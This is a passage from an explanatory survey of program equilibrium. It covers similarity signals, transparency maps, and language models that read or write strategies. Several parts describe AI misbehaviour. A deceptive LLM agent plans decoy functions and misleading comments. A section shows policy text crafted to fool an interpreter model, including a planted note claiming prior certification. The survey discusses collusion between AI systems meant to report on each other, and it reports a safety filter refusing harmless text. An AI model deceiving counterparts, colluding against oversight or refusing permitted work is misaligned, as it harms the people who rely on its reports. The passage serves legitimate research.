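Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and the first person then protects the money with a four-letter password. The second could try to guess it, but a wrong guess leads to prison and a payoff of −999. Without simulation, they start the business and nobody guesses. If simulating deducts little from the second person's payoff, they can simulate the choice of password and take the money for a payoff of 200, leaving the first with −10. The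 first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would prefer a deduction large enough to rule out simulation. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players benefit only if the deduction is above zero but not large enough to rule out simulation.

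## Agents that see only how similar they are

Agents in the real world can rarely read, run or consult an oracle about one another's code. They may still know something about each other, for example that they came from the same code base. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked how far players can get with a single number that measures how different their programs are. They also had a practical reason for asking. A neural network that reads its opponent must take in a network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

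### Diff games

In a diff game, each player submits a policy, a rule that turns a number into an action or a random choice of actions. A diff function compares the two policies and gives each a number, which may include random noise. A low number means the policies are similar. Players with policies π₁ and π₂ and numbers d₁ and d₂ play π₁(d₁) and π₂(d₂), and receive the base game's payoffs for those actions.

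The comparison happens before either policy acts, so there is no chain of simulations or proof search. A third party, such as a mediator both players trust, has to make the comparison. The diff function is part of the game's rules, so each diff function in effect creates a different language.

Philosophers dispute whether a player should cooperate with an opponent who reasons the same way. Brams and Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that the question resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Diff games avoid the dispute because the players are the designers who choose the policies. A designer who changes a policy also changes the number that the opponent's policy receives, so choosing a policy is an ordinary strategic decision.

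### A threshold with noise

Suppose each player chooses a threshold θ, then cooperates if the number they see is at most θ and defects otherwise. Each player's number is |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is noise drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, their numbers never exceed 1, so both always cooperate.

If player 1 lowers its threshold by Δ, both numbers rise by Δ, so player 2 cooperates only if Z is at most 1 − Δ. Player 1 also has the lower threshold, so it cooperates only if Z is at most 1 − 2Δ. Player 2's chance of cooperating therefore falls half as fast as player 1's. By the one-third rule, a third as fast would be enough to deter the change. For Δ up to 1/2, player 1 earns 3(1 − Δ) − (1 − 2Δ) = 2 − Δ.

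| Player 1's threshold (player 2's is 1) | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2, 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9, 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0, 0 |

A small mismatch lowers the players' payoffs slightly, whereas two CliqueBots that differ by a semicolon lose all the gains from cooperation. Because the policy tolerates small mismatches, a defector can exploit it, as the fourth row shows.

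Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with this noise, two thresholds form an equilibrium in exactly two cases: both are 0 or less, or they are equal and lie between 0 and 1. In the first case, both players always defect. In the second, both cooperate with probability θ, their shared threshold, and earn 2θ in the running game. The proof requires that a player gain at least twice as much from the opponent's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. In the running game, they gain three times as much.

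### How noise affects cooperation

The players can still always cooperate if the noise is larger but has the same shape. For example, if Z ranges from 0 to 10, they can both choose thresholds of 10. Removing the noise makes cooperation more fragile. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and player 1 lowers theirs to 0.4. The difference is then 0.6, which is above player 1's threshold but below player 2's, so player 1 defects and earns 3 while player 2 still cooperates. Without noise, the only cooperative equilibrium is for both players to choose a threshold of exactly 0 and cooperate only with exact copies, as CliqueBot does.

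Cooperation also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise has no upper limit, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, and a policy that always cooperates is worse than one that always defects. Oesterheld and colleagues solve the case where a player gains exactly twice as much from the opponent's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. For noise with a single peak, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak, so with normally distributed noise each player cooperates at most half the time. But in the running game, a numerical check of the one-third rule shows that the shared threshold can be about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, where each player cooperates a little over 95% of the time.

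Players might also tamper with the signal. In one variant in the paper, each player tries to set the opponent's number to exactly 0, and the opponent never learns of a failed attempt. Suppose tampering fails with probability *p* and both thresholds are 1. A player who switches to constant defection gains 1 but loses the opponent's cooperation only when tampering fails, which lowers the player's payoff by 3*p* on average. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if tampering fails at least a third of the time.

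### Which outcomes a signal can support

If the diff function always returns the same number, the equilibria are those of the base game. They remain equilibria under every other diff function, as pairs of constant policies, as they do for programs that read code.

For informative signals, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem. If the players choose their actions independently, possibly at random, some diff function makes the result an equilibrium outcome if and only if each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The signal needs only two values, 0 when both players use the agreed policies and 1 when either has changed policy. Each agreed policy plays its part of the outcome on a 0 and punishes the other player on a 1.

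This is Tennenholtz's construction with the comparison built into the signal instead of the program. In the running game it can achieve every payoff in the four-sided region, but only with a signal designed for the particular agreement. The theorem does not show that a natural measure of similarity would support any given outcome.

### When the best equilibrium is an equal one

A second theorem concerns signals that behave more like ordinary measures of similarity. It applies to threshold policies in games that treat both players alike and have additively separable payoffs, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does. The diff function must meet three conditions:

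- **Symmetry.** Swapping the two policies, or swapping which player receives which number, does not change the probabilities.
- **Copies look closest.** A policy is at least as likely to receive a low number against its own copy as against any other policy.
- **High numbers are uninformative.** Whatever action a player wants to take, some policy takes it, or comes as close as one likes, while looking as different as possible from the opponent's policy.

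Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. All such equilibria have the same payoffs, and no other equilibrium gives either player more.

The main reason is that a disadvantaged player can copy the other's policy. Suppose player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always does, so that they earn 5/2 and 1/2. If player 2 copies player 1's policy, the two policies look as similar as possible, and each cooperates at least half the time, so player 2 earns at least 1. Copying fails in the folk theorem's construction because the signal there returns a 1 even for two copies of player 1's policy.

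The theorem guarantees equal payoffs but not cooperation. A constant signal meets all three conditions, yet with it both players get 0 in every equilibrium of the running game.

Oesterheld and colleagues show by example why the theorem needs separable payoffs, symmetry and uninformative high numbers. In one game, players who cooperate must also settle which of them yields, for payoffs of 3 and 1. A similarity signal can secure cooperation, but either player may be the one who yields, so there are two best equilibria, each with unequal payoffs. In another example, player 2 sometimes receives a high number by mistake, even against a copy. If this happens 10% of the time in the running game, player 2 cooperates 90% of the time and earns 2.1, while player 1, who has better information, always cooperates and earns 1.7.

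### Neural networks that learn from the signal

To test whether machine learning can find these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. An action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. Two fixed functions represent full cooperation and full defection, and a player's payoff depends on how close both players' functions are to these, averaged over 50 input points. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. A player gains five times as much from the opponent's cooperation as it loses by cooperating, so cooperating less doesn't benefit it if the opponent's cooperation falls by at least a fifth as much as its own.

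Each policy is a neural network of about 9,000 parameters that receives the ten numbers and the similarity signal. The signal is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on test inputs, plus a little noise. The networks then train by alternating best response, in which each network in turn adjusts its parameters to raise its own payoff while the other stays fixed.

Networks trained from random starting points learned to defect. In all 26 runs at least one player's payoff ended below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. Cooperating with similar policies is a good reply only to an opponent that does the same, and a randomly initialised network doesn't cooperate in this way.

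The researchers therefore added a pretraining stage, in which each network learns to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This teaches it to cooperate at low signals and defect at high ones. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs of alternating best response ended in partial cooperation. Payoffs averaged −2.77 over all 28 runs, about 56% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

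Small random changes to the trained networks almost never improved their payoffs, so the final policies were probably close to an equilibrium, at least against small deviations. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but they quickly became less cooperative once they began to train against each other.

A simplified model in the same paper helps explain why cooperation may be only partial. Suppose a policy's chance of cooperating falls in a straight line from 1 at a signal of 0 to 0 at a signal of *a*. The signal is the average gap between the two policies' chances of cooperating, taken over signals from 0 to 1, plus uniform noise between 0 and 1/2. In the running game, two such policies form an equilibrium only if *a* is at most 1. At *a* = 1, noise makes each copy defect a quarter of the time. Policies with a gentler slope would cooperate more often with their copies, but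 they would respond too weakly to deviations to form an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tried LOLA ("Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness"), which takes into account how one network's update will affect the other's learning. With LOLA, the networks learned to cooperate without pretraining, but only for some settings and random seeds. Of the 128 combinations of settings tested, even the best left both players better off than mutual defection in only 12 of 20 further runs.

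These experiments cover one artificial game. The pretraining method also relies on random opponents being a useful stand-in for uncooperative ones, and its designers expect this to fail in many other games.

### Changing behaviour without changing the signal

All this cooperation depends on a link between what a policy does and the signal it produces. If both players have undetectable deviations, meaning they can switch to any action while looking the same to the opponent, then mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome in the running game, by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues.

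Their proof treats the players separately, so it also applies when only one of them can hide a change. In any pure equilibrium, that player must still play a best reply, which in the running game means defecting. The other player will not cooperate either, because cooperating alone gives −1, while DefectBot guarantees at least 0.

The condition also limits how finely the signal can distinguish programs, because each group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for every action. With eight programs and two actions, the signal can sort the programs into at most four groups.

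In a simple case, each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy that reads only the opponent's tag. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both players defect in every equilibrium, because a player can change the policy while keeping the tag. Cooperation still persists to a degree in some simulated populations. A tag whose carriers cooperate spreads until defectors with the same tag take over, and by then another cooperative tag may have appeared.

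Biologists have discussed a similar idea, the "green beard" gene, which gives its carriers a visible trait, such as a green beard, and makes them help others with that trait. The idea requires that nobody without the gene can have the trait, so that anyone who has it also helps.

### A list of suspects instead of a number

Duclaux and colleagues also model partial information with a transparency map, which assigns a list of probabilities to every program in the library. Each program receives the list assigned to its opponent, which gives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. If each list gives probability 1 to the true program, the players have full transparency. If the map assigns the same list to every program, they learn nothing.

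The researchers build their maps from two measures of distance. The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of library members against which they act differently. The textual distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program. A candidate at distance *d* from the true program receives a probability proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature". Lower temperatures put more of the probability on the true program.

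The table shows the behavioural list a player receives at *T* = 1 when the opponent has submitted DUPOC. The list is based on the eight-program library from the full-transparency study and, again, on the assumption that the undecided short proofs do not exist.

| Candidate | Distance from DUPOC | Probability | Would DUPOC cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 0 | 0.672 | Yes |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0.091 | Yes |
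| OBot | 2 | 0.091 | No |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0.091 | No |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0.033 | No |
| EBot | 4 | 0.012 | No |
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0.005 | Yes |
| DBot | 5 | 0.005 | No |

Each program also has a caution level α. It cooperates if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with is at least α. When two DUPOCs play each other, this total is about 0.77, so they cooperate at α = 0.7 but defect at α = 0.8. If one player switches to DefectBot, the total falls to about 0.04 and the other player's DUPOC defects. DUPOC can now be exploited in principle, because its proofs are about the candidates and the actual opponent may be a different program.

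### Signals from behaviour and signals from text

The two kinds of map are hard to compare at equal temperatures because their distances have different scales. Duclaux and colleagues therefore measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits, so at a transparency of 0.5 the signal removes 1.5 bits on average. They computed the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency for each level of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium under behavioural signals.

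| Caution | Lowest transparency | Information about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.87 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.32 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.44 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.98 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 3 bits |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But in simulations of evolving populations, every population reached full cooperation when transparency was at or above the threshold. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

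In a library of eight programs, these maps give every program a different list, so no player can change programs unnoticed. Cooperation still fails at low transparency because the lists differ too little to change what the opponent's program does. Cooperation can therefore fail even when every deviation is detectable, although undetectable deviations are enough to rule it out.

At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.07 for textual signals and 0.14 for behavioural ones. At a caution of 1, both kinds needed full transparency. Below full transparency, every candidate has a positive probability, so a program with a caution of 1 defects unless it would cooperate with the whole library, which only CooperateBot would do. Each program's action therefore doesn't depend on the list it receives, and the players are back in the base game.

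The advantage of textual signals may not carry over to other libraries. Two programs can have almost the same text and behave very differently, like the Python program that always defects after losing one indentation. Textual signals would be less useful in a library with many such pairs, but a behavioural distance would still separate the programs. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that certain short proofs don't exist. If they do exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer one level above which it always holds.

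Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports more cooperation. They are interested in designers who control what agents can learn about one another. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between the two is collusion, and a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments that gave similarity signals to large language models. The models' responses varied greatly, although some recent models behaved consistently across games, payoffs and prompt wordings. The data used to compute the similarity score had little or no effect on how much the models cooperated. When models read another model's reasoning to judge how similar they were to it, they systematically rated the similarity as high. A rating that is high for every opponent is nearly constant, and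 a constant signal supports only the equilibria of the base game.

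## Neural network weights and natural-language policies as code

A similarity score reduces an opponent to one number. Players could instead disclose everything that decides their actions, even if that is a trained neural network or a policy written in ordinary English. Either can serve as the submitted program, provided the game has a rule for turning it into an action. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

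### What the players have to submit

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model's output depends on its weights, but also on its instructions, its tools and the random selection among possible words.

Suppose both players run the same model and disclose only the weights. A player can then change its private instructions to "always defect" without the opponent seeing any difference. This is an undetectable deviation in the sense of Duclaux and colleagues, so mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. To support cooperation, a submission must include everything that affects the action, and someone must ensure that the submitted file is the one that runs.

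### Testing a network

The test that takes the least computation compares hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, for example 256 bits long. With a good function, any change to the file in practice changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. A program that cooperates only if its opponent's hash matches its own is therefore a CliqueBot for very large files, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem carries over to it.

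The test is also as brittle as CliqueBot, and networks can differ in even more ways than source code can. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Rounding the weights to save memory also changes the hash.

Running the network avoids this problem, as long as the network can't tell the simulation from the real match. Duclaux and colleagues connect this condition to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise a test. A player who has the complete submission can reproduce the real input exactly, but one who can only query a company's server can't rule out that the company treats those queries differently.

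Proving something about a network is harder. The steps of a single run form a proof of what the network outputs on that input, but running the model gives the same information with less computation. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word, so a proof about a 1,000-word answer would need around 10¹⁴ steps.

A proof is more useful when it covers many inputs, but such proofs are harder to find. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network is a linear function. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out many patterns at once, but verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general.

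Two DUPOCs cooperate by Löb's theorem because their short code makes it easy to prove that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A trained network's weights don't guarantee that this is easy to prove, even if the network usually cooperates when it finds such a proof. A designer could put the proof search in a short ordinary program and leave other decisions to the network. Löb's theorem would then apply to the short program, but the program's limit on proof length would have to exceed the size of the opponent's weights.

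Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and large networks. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to help identify features that other agents could condition their actions on.

The remaining option is to have a language model read the submission. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Yue Lin and colleagues argue that raw weights are unsuitable as input because there are so many of them and because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. They propose writing policies as source code instead, which is far shorter and resembles the text language models are trained on.

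| Test | What it establishes | Accepts a rewritten opponent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes | The files are identical | No | Any change to the file breaks cooperation |
| Run the network | Its action in one match | Yes | The network may detect the simulation |
| Prove a property | The property holds for certain | Yes, if a short enough proof exists | Proofs about large networks are very long |
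| Ask a language model | A likely prediction | Usually | Misreadings and misleading text |

### How well language models read strategies

Before language models could help, programs had little success reading one another. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

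In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to find the right answers.

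They tested twelve models on three versions of the code: the original, a masked version without comments or class names, and an obfuscated version in which random strings replaced every name. The ordinary models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, step by step | Obfuscated code, direct answer | Obfuscated code, step by step |
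|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8% | 83.8% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 82.6% | – | 83.4% | – |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 87.6% | – | 84.2% | – |

The best score was 88.0%, by o4-mini on masked code. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%, so some of the direct answers did worse than that. Obfuscation had little effect, which suggests that the better models follow a program's logic rather than its names. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

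Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use randomness. This may be partly due to randomness in the answers used for scoring. A program that defects with probability 10% in each round has a 35% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so a label based on a single run could change if the program were run again.

The task is also easier than predicting an opponent in a program game. The opponent here always cooperates, so the model never has to predict how one program will respond to another that is predicting it.

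### Programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of agents, both using the open-weight model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten "meta-rounds", each agent saw its opponent's previous program, wrote a plan in English and turned the plan into Python. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game, and each received the other's current code while running. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

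They gave the agents one of three objectives:

- maximise your score;
- maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent;
- maximise your score, using deception where it helps.

The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin and loses 2 points when the opponent collects a coin of the player's colour.

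Agents of every type scored best against cooperative agents, which lost some points, but not many, to the other types. Deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead.

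One deceptive agent planned to predict the moves of an opponent that always went for the most attractive coin, then choose its own move with the best resulting score. It also planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and to write comments that never mentioned looking ahead. Its Python program does look ahead, using functions with bland names, but contains no decoy. The program also appears to pass the two coins to the opponent's rule in the wrong order, so it would predict the moves of an opponent that prefers the other colour.

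The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the language model did most of the reading between games, when it wrote the next program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

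This makes the cooperation weak evidence for program equilibrium, because tit for tat needs only the opponent's past moves. Two plain tit-for-tat programs are not an equilibrium of a ten-round game, since a player can defect in the last round and earn 32 instead of 30. A program that read its opponent's code could deter this by checking the code for a last-round defection. Measuring how much reading the code contributes would require comparing these agents with agents that can't see each other's code.

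### Which types survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the average scores. In the Coin Game, every starting mixture led to a population of agents that simply maximise their score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

The paper calls the results approximate program equilibria. Under the definition used here, they are equilibria among three sets of instructions. The simulation does not test whether an agent could gain by submitting some other program.

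Another experiment came closer to testing the original question of whether programs can recognise each other without prior agreement. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate based on similar code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

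The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the code was hard to interpret, which could produce much of this cooperation without recognition. They suggested counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, a test that a defector could pass by adding a list of unused strings.

### Writing a reply to the opponent's code

Lin and colleagues use a language model to write policies as well as to read them. Their algorithm, programmatic iterated best response (PIBR), improves one player's policy at a time:

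1. The language model, o4-mini, receives the opponent's current code and writes a policy in reply.
2. The system runs the new code in a protected environment and records any errors.
3. It plays the new policy against the opponent's and records the moves and rewards.
4. Written criticism based on these records guides a revision of the model's prompt, and the model writes a new policy.

After a fixed number of revisions, the algorithm switches to revising the other player's policy. At the end, it returns the pair of policies with the highest combined payoff it found.

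In three of the test games, each player has three options and both players always receive the same payoff. In the simplest, choosing the same option gives each player 2, 1 or 3, depending on the option. In the Climbing Game, the best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who aims for it gets −30 if the other aims for the second-best outcome, which gives each 7. In the Penalty Game, the players get 10 each if one chooses the first option and the other chooses the third, and they lose points if both choose the first or both choose the third.

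PIBR found the best outcome in the first two games immediately and in the Penalty Game after one revision. It did worse on Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must reach each item of food on a grid and lift it together. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and dropped in later steps. PIBR returned the policies from step 16.

The experiments include no other learning method for comparison, so they do not show how much reading the opponent's code helped. Reading the code could plausibly help in the Penalty Game, where a player needs to know which end the other will choose. In the other two table games, a model could find the best outcome from the payoffs alone.

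Lin and colleagues describe PIBR as a practical form of program equilibrium, but this is only an analogy. The language model reads the opponent's code when it writes a policy, but the finished policy does not. Each policy is therefore a reply to fixed behaviour, and if the process settles, it reaches an equilibrium of the base game, which is mutual defection in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Lin and colleagues justify exchanging code in fully cooperative games, where nobody has a reason to deceive, and in zero-sum games where one system trains both sides.

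### Policies in plain English

In Glass, each player submits a short policy in English instead of source code, and a language model reads two policies at a time to decide what each player does. In each round, one player holds 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Every pair of players meets twice, swapping roles, and each policy also plays itself.

The value of an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing raises the recipient's payoff by 3.43 and lowers the sharer's by 0.68. Two meetings together therefore form a Prisoner's Dilemma with additively separable payoffs, in which a player gains about five times as much from the opponent's cooperation as they lose from their own. In the running game, this ratio is three.

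Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the nine policies in the main tournament. The last column of the table gives each player's score recalculated with the running game's payoffs, which is 3 times the number of policies that share with the player minus the number that the player shares with.

| Policy | Shares with | Shares with | Policies that share with it | Score | Score with running payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
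| Mirror | Policies that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 | 16 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative policies that are not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 | 18 |
| Chivalry | Policies that would share with Generous | 5 | 7 | 57.65 | 16 |
| Conditional cooperator | Policies that show norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 | 14 |
| Anti-exploiter | Policies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 13 |
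| Universalizability | Policies whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 13 |
| Intelligence | Policies whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 | 11 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 | 6 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 | 3 |

Mirror beats the cooperation coalition only if the opponent's cooperation is worth more than five times what a player gives up by cooperating. With the running game's payoffs, the coalition ranks first. Conditional policies do much better than Generous and Selfish in both versions. It is still an equilibrium for both players to submit Selfish, just as it is for both to submit DefectBot.

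Chivalry and the coalition take from each other, although both reward cooperation, because the coalition punishes unconditionally generous policies and Chivalry punishes anyone who exploits them. Glass also modelled populations in which higher-scoring policies become much more common. About 80% of random starting points led to equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, with Generous nearly extinct. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry protected Generous. This second outcome lasts only if a player gains more than four times as much from the opponent's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself, so it would not occur with the running game's payoffs.

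Some of these policies are prose versions of earlier programs and have the same weaknesses. Chivalry resembles the program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot, and the same kind of opponent could exploit both. Universalizability would share with a CliqueBot, because copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other, but the CliqueBot would take. The tournament contained neither kind of opponent, and its rules banned secret signals between policies.

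When two copies of Mirror meet, its text allows either both to share or both to take. Löb's theorem determines the outcome when two copies of FairBot meet, but nothing in Mirror's text does the same. With the language model as interpreter, both copies shared, which Glass attributes to the interpreter, not the policy. Players who submit Mirror therefore rely on an interpreter that leads both copies to share, much as the outcome for players with a reflective oracle depends on which oracle they have.

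To check whether the results depended on the interpreter, Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat all 81 decisions. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 and 78 cases, respectively. The disagreements all concerned subtle classifications, such as whether the coalition should count a policy as too generous. The models could share the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that the readings were correct.

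Claude Fable 5's safety filters also refused to process eight decisions involving Chivalry's harmless text, so another model made them. A game with language-model interpreters therefore needs a rule for refusals, just as a game with ordinary programs needs one for programs that never halt.

Glass also mentions a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, who tested repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways to make language-model agents cooperate. Stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played once. Glass suggests such agents would cooperate conditionally if they could read each other's policies, and proposes adding published policies to the benchmark as another mechanism.

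### When the interpreter makes mistakes

Suppose two organisations face the running Prisoner's Dilemma and submit these policies:

- "We cooperate if the other party's policy would cooperate with this one. Otherwise we defect."
- "Unless the other side's rules would lead it to cooperate with us, we will defect."

CliqueBot would treat two policies as different if their wording differed, but a language model can recognise that they mean the same thing. Suppose each organisation uses a language model to apply its policy, and the model favours cooperation when mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the policies. Each model independently chooses the wrong action with probability *e*.

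Each organisation then cooperates with probability 1 − *e* and earns 2(1 − *e*) on average. If one of them switches to "we always defect", which needs no interpretation, the other cooperates by mistake with probability *e*. The organisation that switched earns 3*e*. Switching does not pay as long as

2(1 − *e*) ≥ 3*e*, that is, *e* ≤ 2/5.

| Chance of a mistake | Payoff from keeping the policy | Payoff from always defecting |
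|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.94 | 0.09 |
| 12% | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Glass's interpreters disagree with each other about 3% of the time, and o4-mini's error rate on masked code is 12%. Both rates are well below the 40% limit, though neither was measured in exactly this situation.

Switching to "we always cooperate" earns 3(1 − *e*) − 1 = 2 − 3*e*, which is also less than 2(1 − *e*). But if each use of the interpreter reduces a player's payoff by *c*, always cooperating is better whenever *c* exceeds *e*. An accurate interpreter therefore brings back the problem that two FairBots face when proof searches reduce their payoffs.

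Let *a* be the chance of misreading a cooperative policy as hostile, and *b* the chance of misreading a defecting policy as cooperative. Cooperation remains stable if 2(1 − *a*) ≥ 3*b*, so an increase in *b* threatens it more than an equal increase in *a*. If *a* is zero, *b* can be as high as two thirds, which matches the one-third rule because defecting policies are then recognized at least one third of the time.

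### Wording aimed at the interpreter

Ordinary mistakes happen by chance, but a player can choose a text that makes a particular mistake likely. One party might submit this policy:

"We cooperate with every party whose policy would cooperate with ours. 'Cooperate' has the meaning given in Annex 4."

One party's policy might use a word that Annex 4, many pages later, defines as defection. Another party might add a note telling any model reading its policy that reviewers have already certified the policy as cooperative. Against an opponent whose interpreter misreads honest policies 3% of the time, such wording is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 2 × 0.97/3, or about 65%, of the time.

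Average error rates are a poor guide to this risk, because a deviating player looks for the worst case. Suppose 1% of misleading texts reliably fool the interpreter, and a player can test drafts on a copy of it. After 300 drafts, the chance of finding one that works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the two honest policies to be an equilibrium, the condition on *b* must hold for every text that a player could submit. The experiments described above don't test this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed meaningful names from programs but did not add misleading ones, and Glass's policies were not written to fool the interpreter.

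Taking a majority vote among three readings reduces the error rate from 12% to about 4% if the mistakes are independent. It helps much less against deliberately misleading wording, since a text that fools a model once will probably fool it again. Using different models helps only if the same text does not fool them all.

A single trusted interpreter that chooses both actions together gives better protection, because it would have to choose a pair that fits its reading of both policies. If it misread the defector's policy as cooperative, it would also make the defector cooperate, and the defector would earn 2, the same as with an honest policy. Glass's interpreter decides each direction separately, so it could read the same policy as cooperative in one decision and apply it as defection in the other.

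If each player keeps control of its own interpreter, the other player can run that interpreter instead of asking a second model to guess what it will do. The run shows the action that Annex 4 produces, however friendly the rest of the text sounds. This kind of simulation requires each player to submit the model and its instructions along with the policy, and two players who both simulate need a random chance of stopping, as in the ε-grounded FairBot.
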